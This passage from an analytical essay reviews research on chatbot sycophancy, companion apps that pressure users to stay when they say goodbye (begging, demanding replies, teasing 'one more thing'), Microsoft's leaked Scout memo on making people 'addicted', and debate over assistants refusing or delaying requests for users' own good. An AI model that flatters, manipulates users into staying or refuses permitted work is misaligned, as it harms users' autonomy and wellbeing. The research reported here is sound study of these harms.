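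A narrower gap is not always an improvement. There is no correct answer when someone decides how much to give a stranger, so a chatbot that moves her towards the middle may have talked her out of a considered preference. Participants became more confident that they had chosen well, but this is doubtful evidence that their choices had improved. The more sycophantic chatbot raised confidence more than the ordinary one did, but apparently reduced errors less.

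### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to disagree about whether sycophantic advice does harm, but they compared different things.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared flattery with | Disapproval | No chat, and stronger flattery |
| Kind of decision | Whether to make amends after a conflict | 30 mostly economic choices |
| Exposure | One reply or one chat | Six or seven short chats in one sitting |
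| Outcome | Stated intentions and letters | Choices, mostly for real money |

The main limitation is that the experiment compared flattery only with disapproval. On the seven-point scale for making amends, the reported effects imply that people who discussed their own conflict averaged about 4.4 after flattery and 4.9 after disapproval. Flattery caused the whole difference if they would have averaged 4.9 without any chat, but disapproval caused it all if they would have averaged 4.4. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

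Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral version, using a second model to remove validating language from the answers. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either the sycophantic or the neutral model. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Disapproval may therefore account for much of what Cheng and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different outcomes, and someone can see a friend's point of view and still not want to apologise.

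The effect of flattery probably also depends on the kind of decision. Someone choosing an investment has little pride at stake, while someone discussing a quarrel has to consider whether she behaved badly. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks involved choices people had not yet made, so nobody had to admit a fault. They suggest that flattery may do more harm when a person's identity or self-image is involved.

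Both experiments took place in a single sitting. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, and a control group had none. People felt more understood by the sycophantic model than by the neutral one, and the gap grew over the three weeks. By contrast, the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking models declined over time.

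Participants who used the sycophantic model were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent as much time with other people. The sycophantic model made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this comparison made those people seem less satisfying. The effect is small, this outcome was exploratory, and mood did not differ between the groups. The researchers also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the results may not apply to everyday use.

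### Whether flattery is an internality

For flattery to be an internality, users must like it now and underweight a later cost.

There is good evidence that people like some flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic model. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This fits the ratings Cheng and colleagues collected. It is also compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's results if people enjoy about as much flattery as ordinary chatbots provide and tire of more.

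The later harm is less certain. A quarrel that nobody mends may lose the user a friendship, but it also hurts the friend, and that harm is an externality. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment comes closest to measuring the user's own loss, because errors cost participants money. The ordinary chatbot helped people there, so its flattery can only have harmed them by depriving them of the further help a more candid chatbot would have given. The experiment did not include such a chatbot. Across tasks, each additional percentage point of supporting arguments went with about 0.011 standard deviations less narrowing of the gap. If that trend continued down to an even split of arguments, the gap would narrow by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22, but this extrapolates beyond the versions they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction, which is a harm to the user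 herself and appeared over weeks.

None of the three studies directly tested whether users underweight the harm from flattery. People who call a flattering model objective have probably not noticed what it leaves out, and the high ratings for conversations that spread false beliefs also suggest unawareness rather than present bias. With present bias, a student might ask on Monday for blunt comments on Friday's draft, then on Friday ask the assistant to be encouraging. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose between styles only once, after a few minutes with each, and nobody knows whether people who had spent three weeks with the flattering model would have chosen it again.

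### Why candour needs weaker grounds

This is weak evidence for a large internality, and a poor reason for refusing to discuss people's quarrels or making them wait for advice. Much less evidence can justify candour, because candour removes no options. If the assistant tells the student that the second half of her essay repeats the first, she can rewrite it, hand it in as it is, or decide that the assistant is wrong. Suppose that empty praise would have given her 1 unit of pleasure, and that fixing the flaw is worth 5 to her after allowing for the extra work. Candour then does more good than harm on average if more than one in five students in her position fix the flaw.

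An assistant also needs to know less about the user to be candid than to refuse. The assistant only has to read her essay to tell her that it repeats itself. Candour is also hardly paternalistic when she has asked for an opinion.

A candid assistant would side with the user when she was right, unlike the disapproving model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, which ignored the facts of each quarrel as completely as the flattering one did. Such an assistant can probably also stay friendly, as long as it includes the arguments that the user has left out. In one of the team's experiments with imagined conflicts, whether a reply's tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how far it swayed people. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattering language did.

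## How products seek engagement and what developers' rules say

A developer decides how candid its assistant is and how the assistant behaves when a user wants to stop. Some companies earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, reply when a user says goodbye.

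Many people say goodbye to chatbots. The researchers searched conversation logs for 60 parting phrases and found at least one in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those with two newer companion chatbots. The share was more than half among the longest conversations.

The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has to guess from session length whether a user has had enough, because people don't say goodbye to a feed. When a user says goodbye to a chatbot, she has told the company she wants to stop, so it can hardly claim to have misread her preferences if the chatbot then tries to keep her.

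### Two hundred goodbyes to each app

The audit covered six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

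Across five of the apps, the share that did ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five. Including Flourish lowers it to 31 per cent.

These rates don't show who is responsible for the replies. A company may have instructed its app to be clingy, but on Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, and the researchers chose popular ones. The simulated user had also exchanged only a few messages, so the audit can't show how the apps treat someone who has used them for a year. Flourish's record suggests that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them.

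### What the replies do to users

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4. The researchers then had them send a goodbye, and the companion gave either a neutral reply or a manipulative one taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

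| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Mentions "one more thing" without saying what | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
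| Pretends to grab the user by the arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

In the audit, 3 per cent of manipulative replies continued the conversation as if the user had not said goodbye. The experiments did not test this sixth tactic.

The "one more thing" reply worked best. People who received it sent almost 16 times as many further messages as those who received a neutral reply (the paper puts the increase at "up to 14×"), and they stayed 82 seconds longer. The ratio is large because hardly anybody writes again after a neutral reply. At the $1.09 an hour that Allcott and colleagues estimated for the temptation of social media, 82 seconds would cost a user about two cents, so the harm from any one goodbye is probably tiny.

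Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. The extra seconds were not a sign of enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again. People repeated that they were leaving in 75 per cent of these conversations and were being polite in 43 per cent. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". A developer who measured engagement by counting messages would include all these replies.

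The tactic doesn't depend on attachment either. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, a "one more thing" message kept people chatting just as effectively after five minutes as after fifteen. Those who got it didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who got a neutral reply.

None of this measures present bias directly. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so those who stayed were not necessarily breaking their own plans. They might also have been glad to hear the last remark. A cleaner test would let people choose in advance when to stop, then compare how the two replies affected them at that point.

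### Why backlash is a weak safeguard

Companies may have a reason to avoid manipulation, because begging and grabbing seem to drive customers away, as the last column of the table shows. Both tactics also made people more inclined to warn others about the app, and the rating for whether the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 to 37 out of 100 after the grab. Participants in the first experiment had complained on Reddit, unprompted, about how "clingy" the chatbot was.

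But the reply that held people longest, a hint at "one more thing", caused no measurable backlash. Readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, yet they were no more likely to want to quit, complain or see the company sued. A developer who tracked cancellations and complaints would therefore drop the reply that describes grabbing the user's arm and keep this one. These readers saw only one such hint, though, and people might object after a month of them.

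### How companies earn money from use

Whether a cliffhanger makes money depends on how the company charges. Most of the companion apps in the audit earned money from subscriptions, extras or advertising. In an invented example, a user says goodbye 30 times a month, a cliffhanger draws 3.4 extra messages each time, and each reply costs the company one cent to generate. The cliffhangers then cost the company about $1 a month for that user.

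- An app that lives on advertising comes out ahead if each extra message brings in more than a cent.
- A service that charges for each message comes out ahead if it charges more than a cent.
- A service with a flat subscription of $20 a month earns nothing from the messages themselves. The cliffhangers pay only if they raise the chance that she renews by more than 5 percentage points.

A flat subscription thus gives a developer little reason to lengthen conversations and some reason to shorten them. It still gives the developer a reason to make the subscriber feel that she can't do without the service. That may be good for her if she renews because the assistant saves her hours of dull work, or bad if she renews because she has lost the ability to do the work herself, but the developer can't tell from its accounts which happened.

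Advertising may soon matter more. In *Should AI Be Addictive?*, Battelle (2026) describes OpenAI as building an advertising platform largely modelled on Instagram's. MediaPost's *Addiction Could Become Microsoft's Hidden Ad Metric* speculates that advertisers, who used to pay for clicks and screen time, could come to value people's dependence on an AI agent that finds and buys products for them. That is conjecture, but the logic is sound, because an agent that works in the background can be valuable to advertisers without holding anyone's attention.

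### The Scout memo

Microsoft's Scout, launched on 2 June 2026, is an agent of this kind. It is an "always-on" assistant for office work that runs on the open-source tool OpenClaw. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Launches AI That Works Like an Executive Assistant* (2026) reports that it appears in a company's email and calendar systems like another employee. On the day of the launch, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* revealed an internal strategy document with a three-phase plan, "from addictive app to agentic platform", whose first phase was "Make people addicted".

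Two days later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that "this is absolutely a non goal!" He wrote that he was not sure what the document was, and that whoever was writing and leaking "this nonsense" might want to work elsewhere. The message went to about 50 top engineers, according to The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan to make Microsoft's AI agent*. A spokesperson said that Scout was meant to help people accomplish tasks and give them time back, not to encourage dependency or increase screen time.

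404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* reports that the document named two executives as authors, one of them Omar Shahine, the corporate vice president in charge of Scout. The document also carried a note that they had written it with AI and that a human had "verified every sentence".

"Addicted" may have been office slang for "keen", but the fuller text of phase one sets out a plan for habit formation. The team would grow the number of users and build tools that make "people depend on it daily", which the document described as already happening. Whether this harms anyone depends on what people come to rely on Scout for. Someone who lets it schedule her meetings has probably lost nothing she would miss. Neither the memo nor Nadella's reply shows how Scout behaves, and low screen time would not rule out heavy dependence, because people can depend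 on an agent they seldom look at.

### Whose preferences the written rules protect

Some developers publish rules for how their assistants should behave. Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses to train its Claude models and treats as the final authority on their character. The document distinguishes helpfulness from "pleasing the user". It asks Claude to consider what a person is asking for, the deeper goal behind the request, the unstated standards she would expect a response to meet, her right to make her own decisions, and her wellbeing. Considering her wellbeing includes giving weight to her "long-term flourishing" as well as what she wants right now.

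OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The version from a year earlier had opened with the broader aims of empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company's licence to operate (OpenAI, 2025). The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models have to do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive.

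Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most directly relevant to present bias, in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, consequences she has overlooked, or a chance to think more deliberately. Examples include a person who would regret sending an angry email and a choice that "seems harder in the moment" but serves someone's deeper commitments.

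OpenAI's standard is close to the long-run standard combined with O'Donoghue and Rabin's condition that the person be fully informed. Anthropic's standard, flourishing, is broader. Suppose the student decides, a month ahead and with all the facts, to spend the term on the college play and barely pass her exams. The assistant should help her do that under the long-run standard, but someone else might think she was making a mistake by the standard of flourishing. Anthropic's wording therefore leaves more room for an assistant's own view of a good life, and depends more on its accompanying limits.

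### How far the rules let an assistant go

Those limits leave an assistant fairly little room to override a user's choices. Anthropic wants Claude to care for users without being paternalistic and to treat them as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix she wants. Similarly, OpenAI says GPT may raise considerations and help the user reflect, but must not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

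Under either rule, the assistant would probably mention the practice she would lose, perhaps ask whether she still wants tonight's essay, and then write it. It would be using the second and third of the six forms of resistance, candid answers and questions. Neither company's example has the assistant delay or refuse for the user's own good.

Stopping there keeps the harm from misjudging people small. Suppose every student who sees the question loses 0.1 to annoyance, and a student who changes her mind avoids the loss of 4 from delegating. The question does more good than harm if it changes the minds of more than one in 40 students who see it. The extra step considered earlier, which imposed a loss of 2, had to deter one in three. The assistant can be wrong about nearly everyone it asks and still help on balance, provided it doesn't ask about every request. Anthropic also counts needless caution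 as a real harm and holds that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

But the mild forms of resistance help least with people who, like the chess players, already know what they are doing wrong. They may need to set their own limits, and a rule that defers to the user's latest request makes those limits easy to undo. Mowshowitz notes that a user can explicitly override many of the Spec's principles, and that GPT should use what it remembers about her without overriding the details of her request. If the student told the assistant yesterday to refuse to write her essay tonight, an assistant that simply obeys her newest message will write it when she asks. This kind of commitment device probably has to be an app setting, outside the conversation, that she can change only after a delay.

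Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. But judging each person individually works better than a fixed rule only where the assistant's errors are smaller than the real differences between people. Askell and colleagues accept that firm rules suit some cases, such as when individual judgement may not be robust enough or when the lack of a firm commitment would create incentives for manipulation. Replies to a goodbye look like such a case, because the user has said what she wants, the developer may profit from ignoring it, and she loses nothing if the assistant lets her go.

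OpenAI also has a fairly firm default against flattery. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but GPT should not take one unasked because they would probably like to hear it. For example, GPT can encourage a student who asks for encouragement, but it should assess her draft objectively if she only seems to hope for it.

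The same update removed most of the detailed guidance on style, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. In February 2025 OpenAI still described a default manner that was warm, empathetic and helpful. Shortening paragraphs to suit users is harmless, but adapting warmth is riskier, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues its early appeal faded while attachment grew. An assistant that learns style from a user's immediate reactions could become warmer than the user would have chosen in advance.

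Microsoft has also drafted rules since the Scout episode. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft was published on 14 September and will guide the company's models from 2027. The draft focuses on keeping humans in control of superintelligence. That kind of control doesn't prevent overuse, because a person can be fully in charge of an assistant and still rely on it more than she would have chosen to.

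### Break reminders

Developers can also discourage excessive engagement through product features outside the model. OpenAI has added break reminders to ChatGPT, which appear during long sessions and are meant to keep users' time there "intentional and balanced".

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues implies that the timing of a reminder matters a great deal. The naive user from earlier wants two items on average but sees five, because each item has a 3/4 chance of hooking her. Suppose a reminder has no downside for her and always makes her stop if she has had enough.

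| Reminder | Unwanted items per visit | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 |
| After the tenth item | 2.7 | −0.7 |
| After the fifth item | 1.8 | +0.2 |

A reminder that appears only in unusually long sessions comes too late to prevent most of the waste, since her average session lasts only five items. A reminder at about the average length makes her visit slightly worthwhile instead of a net loss. Real reminders will help less, because people can dismiss them without thinking, and a reminder that comes too early annoys people in the middle of something useful.

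Reminders, like other short delays, suit idle chat better than delegated tasks, which may take only one message. OpenAI could use its own data to test how well reminders work, by withholding them from a random group of users and asking all users the next day whether they had stayed as long as they wanted.

### Whether assistants follow the rules

A developer's published rules show what it intends, but its models may not follow them. OpenAI unintentionally released a sycophantic model when it updated GPT-4o in 2025. The company now acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to train them on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution, and promises to be open about the differences.

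In a passage that Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. The company described these as exceptions among the subjects on which people sought guidance. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery in relationship advice made people less willing to apologise, so this substantial shortfall may matter. The figures don't show how serious each case was, or whether the user was worse off.

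Rules about reflection are harder to check than rules about flattery. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email illustrates his point, since almost everyone would agree that pausing is wise. The essay is harder because some students will regret delegating it and others won't, and nobody can mark the assistant's reply right or wrong without knowing which kind of student sent the request. Asking the student a week earlier what she wanted would help, but that requires a planned study.

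How an assistant responds to a goodbye is much easier to audit. Anyone can repeat De Freitas and colleagues' test by having a model send an assistant 200 goodbyes and counting the replies that try to keep the user from leaving. But even if none of 200 independent replies is manipulative, as with Flourish, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). On a service that receives a million goodbyes a day, that rate would mean 15,000 manipulative replies a day.

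## Objections to assistants judging what users really want

An auditor doesn't need to judge what is good for users to count how often an assistant pressures them to stay when they say goodbye. Deciding whether an assistant should have questioned a student's request for an essay is harder, because someone has to judge what the student really wants. Critics doubt that this question has a single answer, or that a developer with something to sell would act on the answer honestly.

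### Which self counts

The long-run standard favours what the student wanted yesterday over what she wants tonight, because her long-run view persists. But a persistent view can still be wrong. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes two ways to interpret a reversal like hers. Some people trust the earlier choice because it was made too far in advance to be affected by lapses of self-control. Others trust the later one because they think people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from afar. The student may have planned her evening of writing without remembering how tired she gets by Thursday. Records of her choices cannot show which interpretation is right.

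Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion that never overrules a person's choices. Roughly, option x is better for someone than y if she never chooses y when x is available. If her choices between x and y conflict, the criterion doesn't rank them.

This approach requires separating the thing chosen from the circumstances of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is part of the thing chosen, while the time at which a person decides is part of the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel count hunger as part of the experience, and illness presumably works the same way. Delegating an essay while ill would then be a different option from delegating it while well, but deciding tonight instead of yesterday would not create a new option.

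Delegating is better by this criterion for the student with a friend in town, who would choose it on either day. But the criterion doesn't determine which option is better for the student who changes her mind overnight, and an assistant would most need guidance in cases like hers.

The criterion still rules some things out. If the assistant makes the student with a friend in town wait ten minutes and she delegates anyway, she gets the same essay ten minutes later, an outcome she would not have chosen on either day. Bernheim and Rangel also accept that an analyst may need to leave out choices people make when somebody has confused or manipulated them. If a user stays because a chatbot hinted at "one more thing", her choice is poor evidence that staying was good for her.

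The economist Robert Sugden rejected the search for true preferences. In 2004 he proposed judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they want at the time, whether or not their wants are consistent. On this view, what a student wants tonight is as much her own preference as what she wanted yesterday, and an assistant only needs to leave both options open to her.

Defenders of the long-run standard can cite Bernheim and Rangel themselves, who argue that an analyst can refine the criterion by excluding some choices on principle, and that certain refinements support the judgements behind the standard. So the standard may be correct, but persistence is not a good enough argument for it.

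If the student decides which of her selves should prevail, that decision is also a choice made at a particular time. On Sunday she will probably side with the planner, and tonight with the self who wants the evening off. Her answer still has more authority than a developer's, but it does not show which self is the true one.

Users may have no settled long-run preference for an assistant to find. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, so the student could want a free evening, a good mark and to be someone who does her own work, all at once. They also review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. "Do you still want to write this yourself, as you planned?" and "Shall I get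 started?" would probably draw different answers from the same student. The effect may be small if she has a firm plan, because in the research they cite on how choosing changes preferences, preferences change most when they start out weak or uncertain.

### What an assistant can know

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, economists critical of behavioural paternalism, argue that even if the long-run standard is right, planners lack the knowledge to apply it. A planner would have to know what each person truly prefers, how biased she is, how far she already corrects for her biases, and how those biases interact.

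The last requirement is easy to underestimate. Suppose the student has a β of 0.6 but also thinks the later cost is 18 when it is really 14. Tonight she values delegating at 10 − 0.6 × 18 = −0.8, so her two mistakes cancel out and she writes the essay. If the assistant corrects her estimate, she values delegating at +1.6 and delegates the essay. Suppose the assistant instead leaves her estimate alone and applies a push of 5.6 against delegating, the right size for someone who is only present-biased. On the night her friend visits, the push would lower her value for delegating to 15 − 10.8 − 5.6 = −1.4, and she would stay in and write, although delegating is worth +1 by her own long-run standard.

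Rizzo and Whitman had governments in mind, but an assistant can talk to each user before intervening, which a government cannot do with each citizen before taxing crisps. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much talking helps in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*. In their system, a person types what she intends to do on her computer, such as "study". A language model asks up to two clarifying questions, then compares the answers with a screenshot every two seconds and sends a polite reminder when they don't match. On recordings that mixed two unrelated tasks, asking the questions raised the share of moments the system classified correctly from 80.5 to 87.1 per cent, and the share of distracted moments it caught from 63 to 75 per cent.

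Two questions therefore added useful knowledge, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Choi and colleagues used. But the system detects only whether a person is doing what she said she would. If the student's stated intention is "finish my history essay", asking a chatbot to write it looks on task. A better model might still miss the problem, because nothing on the screen shows how much the lost practice will matter in May.

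Stated goals and memory are also limited guides to what a user wants. A goal the student stated in September is out of date if she drops the course in November. A record of her last three essays may show that she delegated each one at the last minute, but not whether she regretted it. An assistant that remembers everything she has typed still cannot verify that she is ill tonight.

Learning more about users also reduces their privacy. About half of the 22 people who tried the system for a week raised privacy concerns, although the researchers masked sensitive data before storing it. One turned it off to make payments, and another was uneasy when it recognised a private chat and told her not to get distracted. Screenshots also capture messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. When the system asked two questions at the start, letting users correct its mistakes as well raised accuracy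 only from 87.1 to 87.8 per cent, so the questions helped more than the ongoing corrections. Developers should probably ask users what they are trying to do before monitoring them to find out.

The knowledge objection is weaker against an assistant than against a government, because an assistant can find out what a user intends far better by talking with her. The objection still has some force, because the assistant has to guess how large her internality is.

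### Whose values

When people have to guess what is good for somebody else, they tend to consult their own tastes. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, observed this in an experiment in Cologne. They asked 303 people, whom they called choice architects, to decide which options a later participant could have. A typical menu offered three pairs of payments:

| Option | Today | In six months |
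|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
| Middle | €3 | €10 |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 |

The architects could remove one or two of the three options, advise against any of them, or write the later participant a message. Their pay did not depend on these choices. The later participants ranked all three without knowing which were available and received the highest-ranked one that remained, so removing an option could not spare them the effort of resisting it.

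Architects removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the most patient one 5 per cent. About 38 per cent of them never removed anything, while 45 per cent consistently imposed a minimum of patience. Most of those who intervened believed they were helping. They had some reason to suspect a mistake, since someone would prefer the least patient option to the most patient one only if their β were below about 0.36, unless something else made the money urgent.

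The architects seem to have disapproved of impatience itself rather than present bias. In some rounds the researchers postponed every payment by a week, so that no option offered anything immediate. Architects who worried about present bias should have intervened less in these rounds, but they imposed slightly more patience.

Architects' interventions also followed their own tastes. Patient architects set stricter limits than impatient ones, but the impatient ones would have been stricter if architects had been removing the options they themselves found hard to resist. Architects also overestimated how many other people would choose as they did. Both groups expected their limits to affect about the same share of people, even though the patient architects' limits were stricter. Outside the laboratory game, light drinkers were likewise more in favor of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction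 than heavier drinkers were.

The people who design AI assistants have often spent years learning difficult skills, and may think it lazy to delegate an essay when the student thinks it a sensible use of her evening. Rules against refusal would not remove this influence, because designers' tastes could still shape which warnings an assistant gives. In the experiment, even architects who never removed an option advised against the same options that others removed.

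In their defence, the architects imposed much more patience on people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than on people who were content with their impatience. Professional designers can gather that kind of information from users, and unlike the architects they hear complaints. Their work is otherwise hard to compare with a single laboratory session about small sums of money.

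A developer could also use delay, as in the postponed payments, to check whether an assistant is correcting present bias. If a student asks on Monday for help with an essay she would otherwise write the following Monday, both the free evening and the lost practice are a week away. An assistant that discourages her as strongly then as it would on the evening itself is not correcting present bias, and whoever trained it may just dislike delegation.

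### One error, many users

A tutor who mistakes an ill pupil for a lazy one harms her, but she can ask someone else. If ten tutors each had a one in five chance of misjudging her, independently of each other, the chance that all ten would do so would be about one in ten million. Ten copies of one model, however, may well all make the same mistake. The mistake also affects the same kinds of people every time, those in unusual circumstances.

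Scale can also make mistakes easier to correct. OpenAI noticed and reversed its flattering update within days, and nobody could change the habits of a million tutors that quickly. A developer who trains an assistant never to question anybody is also making one decision for everyone. The argument from scale favours mild, easily reversed interventions over both refusal and silence.

A more troubling possibility is that the developer's own interest will be mistaken for care for the user. An assistant that coaches the student through her essay may exchange twenty messages with her, when writing it would have taken one, and a service that charges by the message earns more from coaching. Resisting a request can therefore increase engagement. Calling the goal "long-term" does little to prevent this. Denton and colleagues recount that recommender systems moved from maximising clicks to maximising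 "long-term value", but that platforms mostly measured this value by whether users kept coming back, which often did nothing about overuse and sometimes made it worse.

People also resent being managed. *SwitchTube* reviews research showing that strict tools reduce use more than lenient ones but frustrate people into abandoning them. A student whose assistant refuses to write her essay can paste the request into another one within a minute, and the first assistant then loses the chance to give her candid answers about anything else. The people who leave are likely to be the most tempted, who had the most to gain by staying. A rule for all developers would keep users from switching to a more compliant assistant, but it would also impose any mistake in the rule on everyone. Milder measures lose fewer users, because a student who has to read one question before getting her essay has little reason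 to go elsewhere.

### Choice engines

Some writers think these dangers are manageable and would use AI to correct bias. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, proposes "choice engines", tools that recommend options to a person based on her answers to questions about her situation and preferences. His examples include a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. A present-biased buyer may focus on the $800. An engine could show her which cars are good, better and best for her, while still letting her see the rest.

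Like Allcott and colleagues, Sunstein stresses that uniform measures can miss the people who need them, and he thinks an engine could help those people and leave the rest alone. He distinguishes mild engines, moderate ones that show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks, and highly paternalistic ones that forbid an option. He wants users to keep a high degree of freedom of choice, and he warns that an engine might have its own biases or serve its supplier's interests, for instance by steering employees into pension plans with high fees.

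The proposal suits choosing a car better than deciding whether to delegate an essay. A choice engine can calculate fuel savings from the miles a person drives, so it has most of the information that Rizzo and Whitman think planners lack. The car buyer has also asked for advice about what to choose. The student did not ask whether to delegate her essay, and nobody can look up how much an evening's practice is worth to her.

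### When the motive is the wrong

Another approach avoids estimating the internality. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the law and ethics of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who use their judgement to look after someone else's important interests. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary cannot rely on her judgement when her loyalties are divided. Lange argues that a developer whose desire for engagement shapes an assistant's behaviour is in the same position, whether or not any user is harmed.

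Lange separates three kinds of measurement that a developer might optimise:

- Signals of actual benefit to the user create no conflict.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to the user's interests, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyalty if the developer knows that they mislead and leaves the fault alone because correcting it would reduce engagement.
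- Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue are a conflict of interest in themselves.

A developer should eliminate such a conflict if possible. Otherwise it should neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for retention from those who design the assistant's behaviour and letting independent reviewers examine the training. If neither works, the developer has to stop the conflicted activity.

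Suppose a developer tries having its assistant end answers with an offer to write the next section, and keeps the offer because it brings people back more often. On Lange's account, that is a breach even if users like the offer. It would not be a breach if the developer kept the offer because people who saw it finished more of their work. Outsiders cannot tell which reason the developer had by reading the assistant's answers, so Lange wants developers to record the reasons for their decisions.

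The argument depends on whether developers are fiduciaries. Lange argues that by designing an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user, a developer invites her to rely on it and so undertakes to act in her interest. He limits this claim to long relationships, but includes general-purpose assistants that someone uses for months and entrusts with personal context. A sceptic could answer that a salesman does not become a customer's trustee by being friendly and remembering her name. But a customer can usually inspect the goods, while a user cannot see what the developer rewarded in training. This makes the comparison with trustees fairly persuasive, at least for companions and advisers.

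Lange's theory restrains developers more than it empowers them. It requires them to look for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice, and Lange concedes that the closer observation this involves gives developers a form of power over users. But under the theory, a developer that changes an established assistant mainly because of its own view of what is good for users owes them extra justification and, where possible, a setting that lets them choose otherwise.

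### Training for long-term wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that every AI provider should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. A user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks along with her, or a coach who challenges her. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and she could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues would keep ordinary training for tasks such as coding and summarising.

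One proposal uses the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply is reasonable on its own, but weeks of them can put off an honest look at the situation. The proposal includes three kinds of training signal that could detect this effect. The first, which needs the fewest resources, scores single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third, which needs the most resources, uses follow-ups with users to compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity they led to.

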